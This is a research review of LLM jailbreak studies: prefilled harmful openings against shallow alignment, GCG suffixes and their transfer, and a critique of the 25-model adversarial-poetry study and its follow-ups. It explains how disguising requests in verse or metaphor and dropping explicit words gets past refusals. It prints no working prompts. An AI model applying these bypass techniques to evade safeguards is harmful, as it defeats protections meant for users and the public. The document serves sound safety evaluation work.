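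Even a base model can look safe if its answers begin with a refusal phrase. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of requests harmfully, but starting its answers with a refusal phrase lowered the rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of making the refusal phrase probable and changing little else. The sample answers used in training rarely show an assistant that starts to comply and then refuses. A model that always begins with a refusal also gives reinforcement learning few chances to penalise what might come after a harmful opening.

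The shortcut fails when someone other than the model writes the start of the answer. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

Further training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal made a large difference.

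| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions. After the extra training, supplied openings almost never succeeded, but GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. Shallow alignment therefore explains only part of GCG's success, though perhaps most of it on AdvBench.

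The attention study also suggests that suffixes do more than produce an agreeing opening. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves, many GCG suffixes still made harmful answers more likely than an ordinary filler suffix did. Blocking information from the suffix from reaching the template also defeated most of these attacks.

More recent training methods can make alignment deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed harmful tokens across whole answers about three times as strongly as standard preference training did. The effect persisted well past the opening, and the models resisted supplied openings better. Shallow alignment therefore seems to be an avoidable result of how developers have usually trained models.

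### Why the same suffix can work on different models

Angell and colleagues propose that jailbreaks transfer when two models represent text in similar ways. The mechanisms described above don't explain transfer, because a suffix could draw attention and weaken refusal in one model while having no effect on another with different weights.

They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. To compare two models, they ran both on 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. Similarity is the number of neighbour links that the two models share, divided by the number that appear in either:

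$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, each has 50 that the other lacks, so the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Most of the evidence is not specific to suffixes, because the 33 strategies include many other kinds of jailbreak.

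However, similar models often have the same developer, so similar safety training may explain why jailbreaks transfer between them. Using harmless prompts keeps refusals out of the similarity measure but does not rule out this explanation. Angell and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly by training three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. Similarity increased, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the clearest case, and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator, including suffixes newly made with GCG, became more successful on the imitated model. The imitators had not seen the other models' refusals, so they could not have copied their safety training directly. They may still have learned the other models' style and typical openings, which could also help suffixes transfer.

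The result fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. It also fits Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection tests, in which strings made on one Qwen model worked on other Qwen models but rarely on models from other families. The failure of suffixes to transfer between two sizes of Llama-2 seems not to fit, since one would expect those models to be similar. But Angell and colleagues' account also requires a jailbreak to be strong on its source model, and many of Meade and colleagues' Llama-2 suffixes barely worked on the model they were made for.

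Angell and colleagues conclude that transfer reflects a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. Their evidence is consistent with both explanations. If neither of two models had safety training that covered anything like a strange string, mismatched generalisation would explain why each can fail on it, and similar representations of the string would explain why they fail together.

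### Which explanations compete

The accounts of what happens inside one model can all be true. A suffix may draw the template tokens' attention, so that less information about the request reaches them. The activation then moves away from refusal, the model begins by agreeing, and shallow safety training does little to stop it from continuing. But these studies used different models and suffixes, and none traces a single attack through every step.

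Blocking attention from the suffix to the template and measuring the activation again would test the link between attention and refusal. If hijacking works by weakening the refusal direction, the activation should move back towards refusal as the attack fails. If the attack failed without that movement, hijacking would have to work through another direction or mechanism.

The suffixes that still jailbreak Qi and colleagues' retrained model offer another test of shallow alignment, which predicts that a suffix should stop working once the model has learned to recover from a harmful opening. If these suffixes keep the activation away from refusal throughout the answer, they do more than produce the opening. Otherwise, the retraining may just have been incomplete.

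To separate the effect of similar representations from that of similar safety training, researchers could instead give copies of one base model different safety training, give different base models the same safety training, and measure transfer within each group. If Angell and colleagues are right, suffixes should transfer more among the copies.

A simpler first test would be to take suffixes found by attacking Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama-2-7B-Chat and try them on the original. The imitation had the same base model but was much easier to attack. The test would show whether the two still share a weakness that is hard to find by searching on the original.

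## Poetry as a jailbreak: the test on 25 models

The idea for the main study of poetic jailbreaks came from adversarial suffixes. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote it, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team had wondered whether a poem could surprise a model the way a calculated suffix does, without the mathematics. The team works at Icaro Lab in Rome, a collaboration between the AI safety company DexAI and Sapienza University. In November 2025, Bisconti and colleagues reported that harmful requests succeeded far more often in verse than in prose on most of the 25 models they tested. That result is hard to dispute for most of the models, but some of the claims they based on it are much weaker.

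### The poems and the test

The researchers wrote 20 poems themselves, in English and Italian. Each one expresses a harmful request through imagery while leaving its purpose clear. The poems cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, the manipulation of people, and *loss of control*, meaning AI systems that copy or modify themselves without oversight. Nobody on the team was a specialist writer. Matteo Prandi, who was also on the team, has said that "adversarial riddles" would have been a more accurate name, according to Landymore in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*.

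The team also took 1,200 English prompts from AILuminate, 100 in each of its 12 hazard categories. Half are phrased as if the writer has relevant skills, and half as if the writer doesn't. The language model DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into verse in a single step, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The team discarded the results that no longer fitted their hazard category (under 1%). DeepSeek-R1's instructions may have led it to change more than the form of the requests, in which case verse is not responsible for the whole effect.

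The team sent each prompt once to each model. Sending 1,200 prompts in prose and the same 1,200 in verse to 25 models produced about 60,000 answers, and the hand-written poems added 500 more. Three language models labelled every answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people settled the uncertain cases.

An attacker who could try several poems for the same request would presumably do better than these single-attempt rates suggest.

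### Results

The hand-written poems drew unsafe answers 310 times out of 500 (62%). Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, and GPT-5-nano gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 45% of the poems, Claude Opus 4.1 to 35% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10%.

No poem worked on all 25 models. The two most successful each worked on 21, and the least successful worked on six. The average success rate was 78% for poems about cyberattacks, 68% for loss of control, 53% for weapons and 44% for manipulation. With only three to seven poems on each subject, a few unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the difference.

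Bisconti and colleagues report no results for prose versions of these 20 requests, so we can't tell from the 62% how much difference verse made. They do report both versions for the AILuminate prompts. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8.08% of those prompts in prose and 43.07% in verse, a rise of 35 percentage points.

| Developer | Models tested | 20 hand-written poems | AILuminate, prose | AILuminate, verse | Rise in points |
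| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 92% | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62.15 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 87% | 21.89% | 70.65% | 48.76 |
| Google | 3 | 88% | 8.86% | 65.76% | 56.91 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2 | 80% | 6.32% | 62.20% | 55.87 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 75% | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46.15 |
| Meta | 2 | 70% | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38.19 |
| xAI | 2 | 40% | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23.11 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 26% | 1.76% | 8.71% | 6.95 |
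| Anthropic | 3 | 30% | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3.12 |
| All | 25 | 62% | 8.08% | 43.07% | 34.99 |

Few models' rates of unsafe answers are close to the 43% average. Twelve models gave unsafe answers to more than 55% of the AILuminate prompts in verse, and seven, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, did so for fewer than 10%. OpenAI's average is higher than Anthropic's only because of its open-weight models, especially gpt-oss-20b at 23.26%. The three GPT-5 models average 3.8%, less than the average for the three Claude models.

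Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers fell by 1.68 points, from 2.27% in prose (about 27 answers) to 0.60% in verse (about seven), a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. Odd phrasing may make Haiku more likely to refuse, or Haiku may have missed what the poem was asking for more often. The published labels don't distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of answer count as safe. GPT-5-nano's rise of 0.65 points, or about eight answers, could easily be chance. Verse therefore clearly raised the rate on 23 of the 25 models, although the paper's text reports a rise on all of them.

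This affects what "universal" can mean in the paper's title. The lab's follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), uses the word for attacks that have "non-trivial" success on every model family without being adapted to any of them. The average attack success rate rose for all nine developers, but Anthropic's rise of three points is trivial compared with DeepSeek's 62.

There is better evidence that verse works on many kinds of request. The rate rose in all 12 hazard categories. The smallest rise was for sexual content, from 11.90% to 36.54%, and the largest was for privacy, from 8.07% to 52.78%. Some AILuminate categories include requests that a model might reasonably answer, but the rise was also large for weapons capable of causing mass casualties, from 6.81% to 45.13%.

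Nearly every model did worse on the hand-written poems than on the machine-written ones, and the relative gap was widest among models that had seemed resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 9.69% of the machine-written poems but 45% of the hand-written ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 8.94% and 50%. A low rate on machine-written poems is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist a carefully written one.

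Pierucci told DW that people are apparently still better at writing poetry. That may be part of the reason for the gap, but the two sets of poems also cover different subjects. On weapons, which both include, the average rates are much closer, at 53% and 45%. Selection could also contribute, because a caption in the paper calls the hand-written poems the "top 20", which suggests that the team picked them from a larger number. If it picked poems that had already worked on some of these models, 62% is higher than new poems of the same quality would achieve.

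### "18 times" and other discrepancies

The paper's abstract gives success rates for verse "up to 18 times higher" than for prose. That figure describes one model, Qwen3-Max, where the success rate rose from 2.93% for prose to 55.44% for verse. The ratio of the two rates is 18.9, and the increase is 17.9 times the prose rate. No other model has a ratio above 11.

A ratio like this depends heavily on a small number of prose answers. For Qwen3-Max, 2.93% is about 35 unsafe prose answers. If the judges had labelled another 35 unsafe, the ratio would have halved, but the rise would have shrunk only from about 53 percentage points to 50. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 has the largest rise, 67.90 points, but its ratio is less than nine. For all the models combined, the verse rate is 5.3 times the prose rate.

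The paper's introduction gives a different multiple, "up to three times" across developers. This is too low, because the ratio in the paper's own figures ranges from 2.5 for Anthropic to 9.8 for Qwen.

Several other statements in the text also disagree with the tables:

- The text has 13 models above 70% on the hand-written poems. The table has 12, plus three at exactly 70%.
- The text has five models below 35%. The table has four, plus two at exactly 35%.
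- The abstract has "some providers exceeding 90%". Only DeepSeek's average does.
- The text counts eight poems about weapons and three about loss of control, but the results list seven and four.

These slips don't affect the main result. A more serious problem is the comparison with the jailbreaks that MLCommons, AILuminate's maker, uses in its tests. Bisconti and colleagues write that those techniques doubled the rate of unsafe answers from about 10% to 20%, while poetry multiplied it by five. Their table, however, puts the MLCommons figures at 20.11% before the jailbreaks and 39.93% after. The final rates are almost the same, 40% for the established techniques and 43% for verse. Poetry has the larger multiple mainly because the prose rate was 8% in the poetry study and 20% in the MLCommons evaluation.

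Verse still appears to raise the attack success rate more, by 35 percentage points against 20. But the two evaluations used different judges, and the researchers acknowledge that they are not directly comparable. Finding out whether poems beat other single-turn jailbreaks would require testing both on the same models, with the same judges labeling the answers.

### Do smaller models resist better?

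Bisconti and colleagues report a "scale paradox", in which smaller models refuse harmful poems more often than larger ones from the same developer. In their main example, the GPT-5 family, the hand-written poems succeeded in 10% of attempts against GPT-5, 5% against GPT-5-mini and 0% against GPT-5-nano.

With 20 poems, those percentages stand for two answers, one answer and none. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate in $n$ attempts, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

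$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Two successes in 20 give an interval of about 3% to 30%. One success gives 1% to 24%, and none gives 0% to 16%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the three models on the hand-written poems. The intervals also assume the poems are a random sample of those an attacker might write, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

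The AILuminate prompts are a better test because there are 1,200 of them. The margin of error is under three percentage points for a rate near 50%, and smaller for low rates.

| Family, larger models first | 20 hand-written poems | AILuminate, verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, mini, nano | 10%, 5%, 0% | 6.14%, 3.73%, 1.47% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | 50%, 65% | 8.94%, 23.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 35%, 45%, 10% | 5.45%, 9.69%, 0.60% |
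| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 100%, 90%, 75% | 66.73%, 65.79%, 64.77% |
| Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B | 90%, 70% | 55.44%, 69.05% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Scout | 70%, 70% | 43.44%, 49.61% |
| Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 35%, 45% | 34.40%, 35.58% |
| Mistral Large, Mistral Small | 85%, 80% | 69.42%, 65.46% |

The claim holds for GPT-5. The differences are small in absolute terms but larger than chance would usually produce, and they remain after subtracting each model's prose rate. Mistral's two models also fit the claim, but less clearly.

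The gpt-oss models contradict the idea that smaller models resist verse better. The smaller one gave unsafe answers to 23.26% of the prompts in verse and the larger one to 8.94%, and the smaller also did worse on the hand-written poems. The smaller Qwen model looks safer on the 20 hand-written poems but less safe on the 1,200 prompts in verse, and the larger sample deserves more weight. Llama 4 Scout, the smaller of Meta's models, has the higher rate in verse, but it was also worse in prose. Verse raised the rate by 38 percentage points on both Meta models, which is evidence that size made no difference to the effect of verse.

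The other families show little sign of a trend with model size. The three Gemini models are within two points of one another on the AILuminate prompts, although they looked well separated on the poems. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, is the most resistant, but Opus, the largest, does better than the mid-sized Sonnet. The researchers write that Grok shows the same trend as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 Fast, presumably the smaller model, has the higher attack success rate in both tests.

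Which models are smaller is partly a guess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the sizes of their GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, so the order in the table relies on their names and places in the product range. OpenAI did publish the sizes of the gpt-oss models, where the claim fails most clearly. Models in one family can also differ in their safety training.

Bisconti and colleagues offer three explanations for their paradox. Small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, they may have seen less literature in pretraining, or they may default to refusing unusual input. The first resembles GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to understand requests in Base64. It would also make a model look safer than it is, because the judges counted a vague, harmless comment on a poem's imagery as safe. Asking each model to restate the poems in plain prose would test the first explanation. If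 GPT-5-nano restated them accurately but still refused, its low rate would suggest robust safety training.

The current evidence supports the researchers' narrower conclusion that a model's developer is a much better predictor of its resistance to verse than its size is. Whether a model's weights are open is also a poor predictor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, failed on all 20 hand-written poems, while gpt-oss-120b, an open one, failed on half.

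### The judges

The three judges were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The team chose open-weight models so that other researchers could repeat the evaluation. But all three were among the 25 models tested, so each voted on its own answers, and DeepSeek-R1 had also written the verse.

A judge model whose training did not lead it to refuse a request may also fail to label its own answer harmful. There is a hint of this in the judges' own results. On the AILuminate prompts in verse, DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.57%, against 71.94% and 76.71% for the other two DeepSeek models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 39.04%, against 64.72% for Kimi K2, and gpt-oss-120b did better than gpt-oss-20b. But differences in training could explain all of this, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the three DeepSeek models on the prose prompts, which leniency towards itself would not predict. A biased vote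 also changes the outcome only when the other two judges disagree. The team could test for bias by recounting without each judge's votes on its own answers.

The definition of "unsafe" matters more for interpreting the percentages. It covers instructions and technical details that would help somebody cause harm, but also responses that go along with a harmful request. An answer that accepted the request but offered nothing useful could therefore count as a successful attack. This is closer to the intent-to-comply standard of *A Coin Flip for Safety* than to StrongREJECT's measure of useful help.

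Press coverage has sometimes missed that labelling an answer unsafe does not show it was accurate or usable. The Independent reported that the researchers could obtain information for building nuclear weapons with a success rate between 40% and 55%. Those figures apparently correspond to two poems on nuclear subjects, to which 14 and 10 of the 25 models gave answers labelled unsafe.

The judges applied the same definition to prose and verse, so the definition alone cannot have produced the gap between the two. It could have widened the gap if poems often led models to agree to requests without giving any details.

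Five people checked the judges by providing 2,100 labels for 600 answers. The paper's introduction gives this sample as 5% of all answers, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%. The researchers describe the agreement between people and judges as strong, but separate error rates for prose and verse would be more informative. Judge error could not plausibly explain the result for DeepSeek's models, because the judges would have had to mislabel more than half of the harmless answers to verse while labeling nearly all the answers to prose correctly. For the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose rates rose by only a few points or less, a modest difference in error rates could explain most of the change.

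Bisconti and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their argument that they judged conservatively and that their rates are therefore probably a lower bound. In the same passage, they point out that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the reported rates too high. They also take their low prose rate, 8% against MLCommons' 20%, as a sign of conservative judging, but the gap could also come from testing different models.

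### Replication and newer models

The team has not published the hand-written poems. Landymore reports that Prandi called them too dangerous to release, though he also said that almost anybody could write such poems. According to The Independent, Bisconti said the team withheld them because the method is easy to replicate. The team alerted the developers before publication and offered them the full dataset. When Euronews (2025) reported on the study at the start of December, only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the findings.

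Withholding the poems is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't check the 62% figure without them. They can't see whether each poem kept its request recognisable, whether the "unsafe" answers addressed that request, or how the team arrived at these 20 poems. The comparison between prose and verse is easier to repeat, because other researchers can rewrite the public AILuminate prompts as poems. Their poems would be different, so a failure to match the 43% would not show that the original figure was wrong.

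The closest thing to a replication comes from the same lab. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) report a rise from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse on Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models. They took prompts from the same benchmark and again used DeepSeek-R1 to write the verse, so the study extends the result to another model but does not test it independently.

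Developers have since released successors to most of the 25 models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six were among the original 25: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-Max, the two gpt-oss models and the two Llama 4 models. The benchmark did not retest the poems, and none of its five styles is verse.

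The results suggest caution about Haiku. In 2025 it gave unsafe answers to only 0.60% of the machine-written poems, but it gave them to 25.5% of the rewritten prompts, more than Opus 4.6 (15.6%) or Sonnet 4.6 (9.2%). The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 8.94% to 55.6%. The new attacks also give the model an analytical task, and the judges had instructions to label an answer unsafe when in doubt, so these increases don't mean that either model became less safe. They show that a model can resist automatically written verse and still be vulnerable to other rewritings. Bisconti made a similar point about guardrails in The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), calling poetry "just one example" of the styles that can get past them.

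No public study appears to have tested the 20 hand-written poems on the newer models, which could resist poetic jailbreaks better or worse than the models they replaced.

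## Whether the poetic form is what defeats the refusal

Bisconti and colleagues concluded from the 25-model test that a change of style alone can get a request past safety training. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The poem makes the same request as the prose prompt.
2. The poem differs from the prose prompt only in style.
3. The model refuses the prose prompt.
4. The model gives a harmful answer to the poem.

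If all four are true of enough pairs of prompts, only style can explain the difference. There is good evidence that models usually refuse the prose, and fairly good evidence that many answers to the poems are harmful. The evidence that only style changed is much weaker, because the model that wrote the verse seems to have been told to disguise the requests as well as rewrite them as poems.

### Do models refuse the prose?

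For the machine-written poems, they mostly do. Bisconti and colleagues give no pair-by-pair counts, but their average rates for prose and verse set limits on them. Take each request to each model as one pair, and let $b$ be the share of pairs that were unsafe only in verse and $c$ the share that were unsafe only in prose. Then

$$b - c = 43.07\% - 8.08\% = 34.99\%$$

Since $c$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at least 35%, and it cannot exceed 43%, the share of pairs where the answer to the verse version was unsafe. So for between 35% and 43% of pairs, the model's answer was safe in prose and unsafe in verse.

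There are no published results for prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems. The closest substitute comes from Sorokoletova and colleagues, who tested two sets of prompts on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Prompts | Unsafe in prose | Unsafe in verse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate, verse by DeepSeek-R1 | 125 of 1,197 (10.44%) | 563 of 1,200 (46.92%) |
| 20 matched pairs, labelled by hand | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

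Verse made almost no difference on the small set. That set has as many poems as the 2025 hand-written collection and covers the same four subjects, but the researchers do not say whether the poems are the same.

Twenty pairs are too few to show that verse has no effect. Treating the two groups as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −23 to +32 percentage points. The rise of 36 points on the large set lies just outside that interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch. The prose results account for more of the mismatch than the verse results, since Qwen gave unsafe answers to 30% of the prose requests here and only 10% in the large set. Qwen may tend to answer these requests whatever their form, or the people labelling the small set may have been stricter than the model judges. If these are the 2025 poems, most of their success, at least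 with Qwen, had little to do with verse.

### Does the poem make the same request?

Bisconti and colleagues checked that each machine-written poem still belonged to its original hazard category. A category is much broader than a request, so a poem could turn a question about one kind of fraud into a question about another and still pass the check.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 370 harmful requests in four ways, none of them verse, and had a model rate whether each new version kept the original intent. They then tested five models on all the versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of 27.8% of the requests, or 25.9% when they excluded versions that had lost the intent. Loss of intent therefore made little difference to their results, but it could matter more for poems,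 because verse usually departs further from the original wording than a paraphrase does. Bisconti and colleagues accept that some drift in meaning is inherent in writing verse.

A reply is hard to judge when the metaphor in the prompt also has a harmless reading. For example, a reader might send the library chatbot, which must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, a poem asking whose hand put out the candle in the house on the hill. If the chatbot only discusses candles, it has missed the question and broken no rule. If it names the murderer, it has understood the metaphor, and the poem did convey the request. But if it describes the butler snuffing out a candle, a librarian who knows what the reader meant might call that a spoiler, though it is a fair answer to the poem as written.

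A specific harmful answer is good evidence that the model worked out the request, but weaker evidence that it should have refused. If a poem's harmless reading is the more natural one, a model that refused it would also have to refuse many innocent poems with similar imagery. It would help to have readers who had not seen the original requests write down what each poem asks for, and to give the models similar poems that contain harmless requests. Bisconti and colleagues report neither control.

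The paper states that the purpose of each hand-written poem is unambiguous. The only sample it includes is a harmless stand-in about a baker, which read literally is a request for instructions on making a layered cake. Readers can see the style from this sample, but they can't judge how clear the real poems were.

### Are the answers harmful?

The judges in the 2025 study could label an answer "unsafe" just for going along with the request. Bisconti and colleagues print two unsafe answers as examples. One promises steps for getting into a "veiled sanctum", but it still uses the poem's imagery, and the excerpt ends before it is clear whether the steps apply to a real system.

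Zhou and colleagues' judge recorded separately whether an answer was a refusal and whether it gave usable harmful help. When they translated the requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its harmful answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made the translation look like an effective jailbreak.

Galisai and colleagues' benchmark of other literary styles has a related problem. The judging instructions they published give the judge model the answer but not the request, so it can assess whether the answer is harmful in general but cannot check whether it provides what the original prompt asked for.

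None of this makes it likely that most answers to the poems were harmless, because the definition of "unsafe" mainly covers practical help. But the 43% probably includes some answers that would not have helped an attacker, and nobody has published an estimate of how many.

### Did only the style change?

Bisconti and colleagues say that verse was the only manipulation in their study. They also say they told DeepSeek-R1 to preserve the request and not to enrich or optimise the harmful content.

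Sorokoletova and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members, later published the instruction they used to generate their own poems by machine. It called for hiding the request as well as putting it in verse. It also made getting a harmful, practical answer an explicit goal, which goes beyond changing the form, and it did not forbid enriching the content.

The two studies may not have used exactly the same instruction, since the printed version has four sample poems and the 2025 paper mentions five. But the studies share a team, a benchmark and a rewriting model, so the two instructions were probably closely related. If so, the comparison between prose and verse changed at least two things at once.

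| | Request stated openly | Request disguised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 8.08% | not measured |
| Verse | not measured | 43.07% |

The rise of 35 points runs diagonally across this table. One of the missing results would be enough to split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{43.07 - 8.08}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{(d - 8.08)}_{\text{disguise}} + \underbrace{(43.07 - d)}_{\text{verse}}$$

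Here $d$ is the unknown success rate, in per cent, of disguised requests in prose. If $d$ were 40, disguise would account for about 32 of the 35 points and verse for 3; if $d$ were 10, disguise would account for only 2 and verse for 33. The success rate of requests stated openly in verse is also unknown. Measuring it could give a different split, because disguise may work better in a poem than in prose, so a full test would measure both rates.

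The poems in Sorokoletova and colleagues' study were also, on average, 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Nobody has tested prose prompts padded to the length of the poems.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that poetic form must be the main cause because the attack success rate rose in every hazard category. This shows that the effect isn't limited to one topic, but disguising requests would presumably also work across topics, so it gives no reason to prefer verse as the explanation.

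Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, makes a similar objection from literary studies. The original study does not vary metre, rhyme or figures of speech separately, so its results could come from verse or just from prompts that are more complex and unfamiliar than usual. Queiroz suggests comparing poems with experimental prose in the tradition of Gertrude Stein and James Joyce, which is at least as strange as verse but has no lines or metre. If such prose worked equally well, unfamiliarity would have to be the explanation.

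Despite its title, Queiroz's paper is an essay and reports no experiment. Queiroz argues that models need testing in Portuguese, whose verse forms and grammar differ from those of English. Whether Portuguese verse works as a jailbreak is still unknown. Queiroz also noted in December 2025 that the main result had not been independently replicated, and no other group appears to have published a replication since.

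### Taking the poems apart

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledged that they had not isolated which parts of a poem defeated the refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to, using *ablations*, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what changes. They listed features of verse such as sound patterns, word choice, sentence structure, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. Using 30 pairs of prompts, they removed each feature from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that had not.

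No single feature was decisive. On average, changing one feature changed the outcome for about 16% of the prompts. Removing the rhyme made 5 of the 30 poems fail. Adding rhyme to the prose made 7 of the 30 prompts succeed, but the researchers had replaced explicit words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and they attribute all seven successes to those replacements.

They then tested vocabulary directly. Putting the explicit terms from the prose prompts into the poems changed the outcomes, but swapping in fairly neutral terms did not. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result suggests that the model's refusals depend partly on particular words common in its safety training, and that the poems worked partly because they lacked those words.

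The researchers concluded that poems succeed because they accumulate irregularities and lose explicit vocabulary, and that a prompt can succeed without following the conventions of poetry at all. In one example, the prompt still succeeded after they removed several features of its metre, and the model gave a safe answer only when almost nothing poetic was left. Adding or removing purely figurative lines in the same prompt made no difference.

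These results are better evidence that no single feature is decisive than evidence of what makes the poems succeed. With 30 prompts, 5 changes in outcome are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The researchers point out that the features also overlap, because removing a rhyme alters sound, rhythm and word choice too. The test seems to have started from pairs in which the poem had succeeded and the prose had failed. Some of those outcomes were probably borderline, so almost any edit might have reversed them. A useful control would be to reword each poem while keeping all its poetic features, then count how often the outcome changes.

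The ablations count against the claim about style if "style" means metre, rhyme and line breaks, because those features mattered little on their own. If style also includes replacing explicit words with metaphors, the claim is easier to defend but less surprising, since it then means only that some rewordings of a harmful request get past refusal. Wei and colleagues had already shown this in 2023 with encoded requests, which keep the whole meaning but change every visible character.

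### Whether the model notices that it is reading verse

A model might fail to refuse harmful requests written as poems because it processes them as unusual prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from the model's internal numbers. If a probe can tell verse from prose using those numbers, the information is present in the model.

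They recorded Qwen3-14B's attention while it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. They then reduced the record for each prompt to 72 averages, one for each combination of three stretches of the answer, four groups of layers and six categories of word or punctuation mark in the prompt. The categories included figurative language and the harmful content itself.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
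| --- | --- |
| Whether the prompt is prose or verse | 98.5% |
| Whether the answer to a prose prompt is unsafe | 67.3% |
| Whether the answer to a poem is unsafe | 65.8% |

For comparison, a probe that labelled the answer to every poem safe would be right 53% of the time. More flexible classifiers did no better at predicting safety. The researchers infer that the model detects poetic form largely separately from harm, and that jailbreaks succeed because the two processes are not connected.

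A simpler explanation for the 98.5% is prompt length. Within one attention head, the weights given to all earlier tokens add up to 1, so each token in a longer prompt tends to get less. With attention spread evenly, each token of a 30-token prompt would get about 0.033, and each token of a prompt 3.3 times as long would get 0.010. The probe used averages per token, so it could have separated many of the poems from the prose by length. The features that contributed most to its predictions fit this explanation, since higher average attention to punctuation and to function words such as "the" pointed towards prose. The probe may well have detected something about verse too, but it would need to be tested on prose of the same length.

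The safety figures are also hard to interpret. A person reading the first 50 tokens of an answer could usually tell whether the model was refusing, but Sorokoletova and colleagues' 72 numbers, which come from the same tokens, predict the answer's safety only slightly better than guessing. This suggests that the averaging discarded most of the relevant information. The researchers accept that averaging smooths over local detail, and they suspect that the important processing happens in parts of the model other than attention. If so, the low accuracy shows that these measurements are poor predictors of refusal, and it leaves open whether recognising verse and detecting harm are separate processes.

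All of these results come from one model with 14 billion weights, run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers chose it because it was the largest their computing budget allowed. They expect other models to behave similarly but have not tested any.

### Other changes of wording and style

If style alone defeated refusal, other changes of style should too. The evidence that they do is mixed, and the size of the effect seems to depend on what else changes with the style.

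Zhou and colleagues' four rewordings had little effect on average. They tested each rewording on five models, and only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant change. Five of those were reductions in harmful answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the requests were in Chinese. Each comparison could have missed a small effect, but an effect as large as the one reported for verse would have been obvious. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies. Its rate rose by 57 percentage points in verse, but none of the four rewordings raised it.

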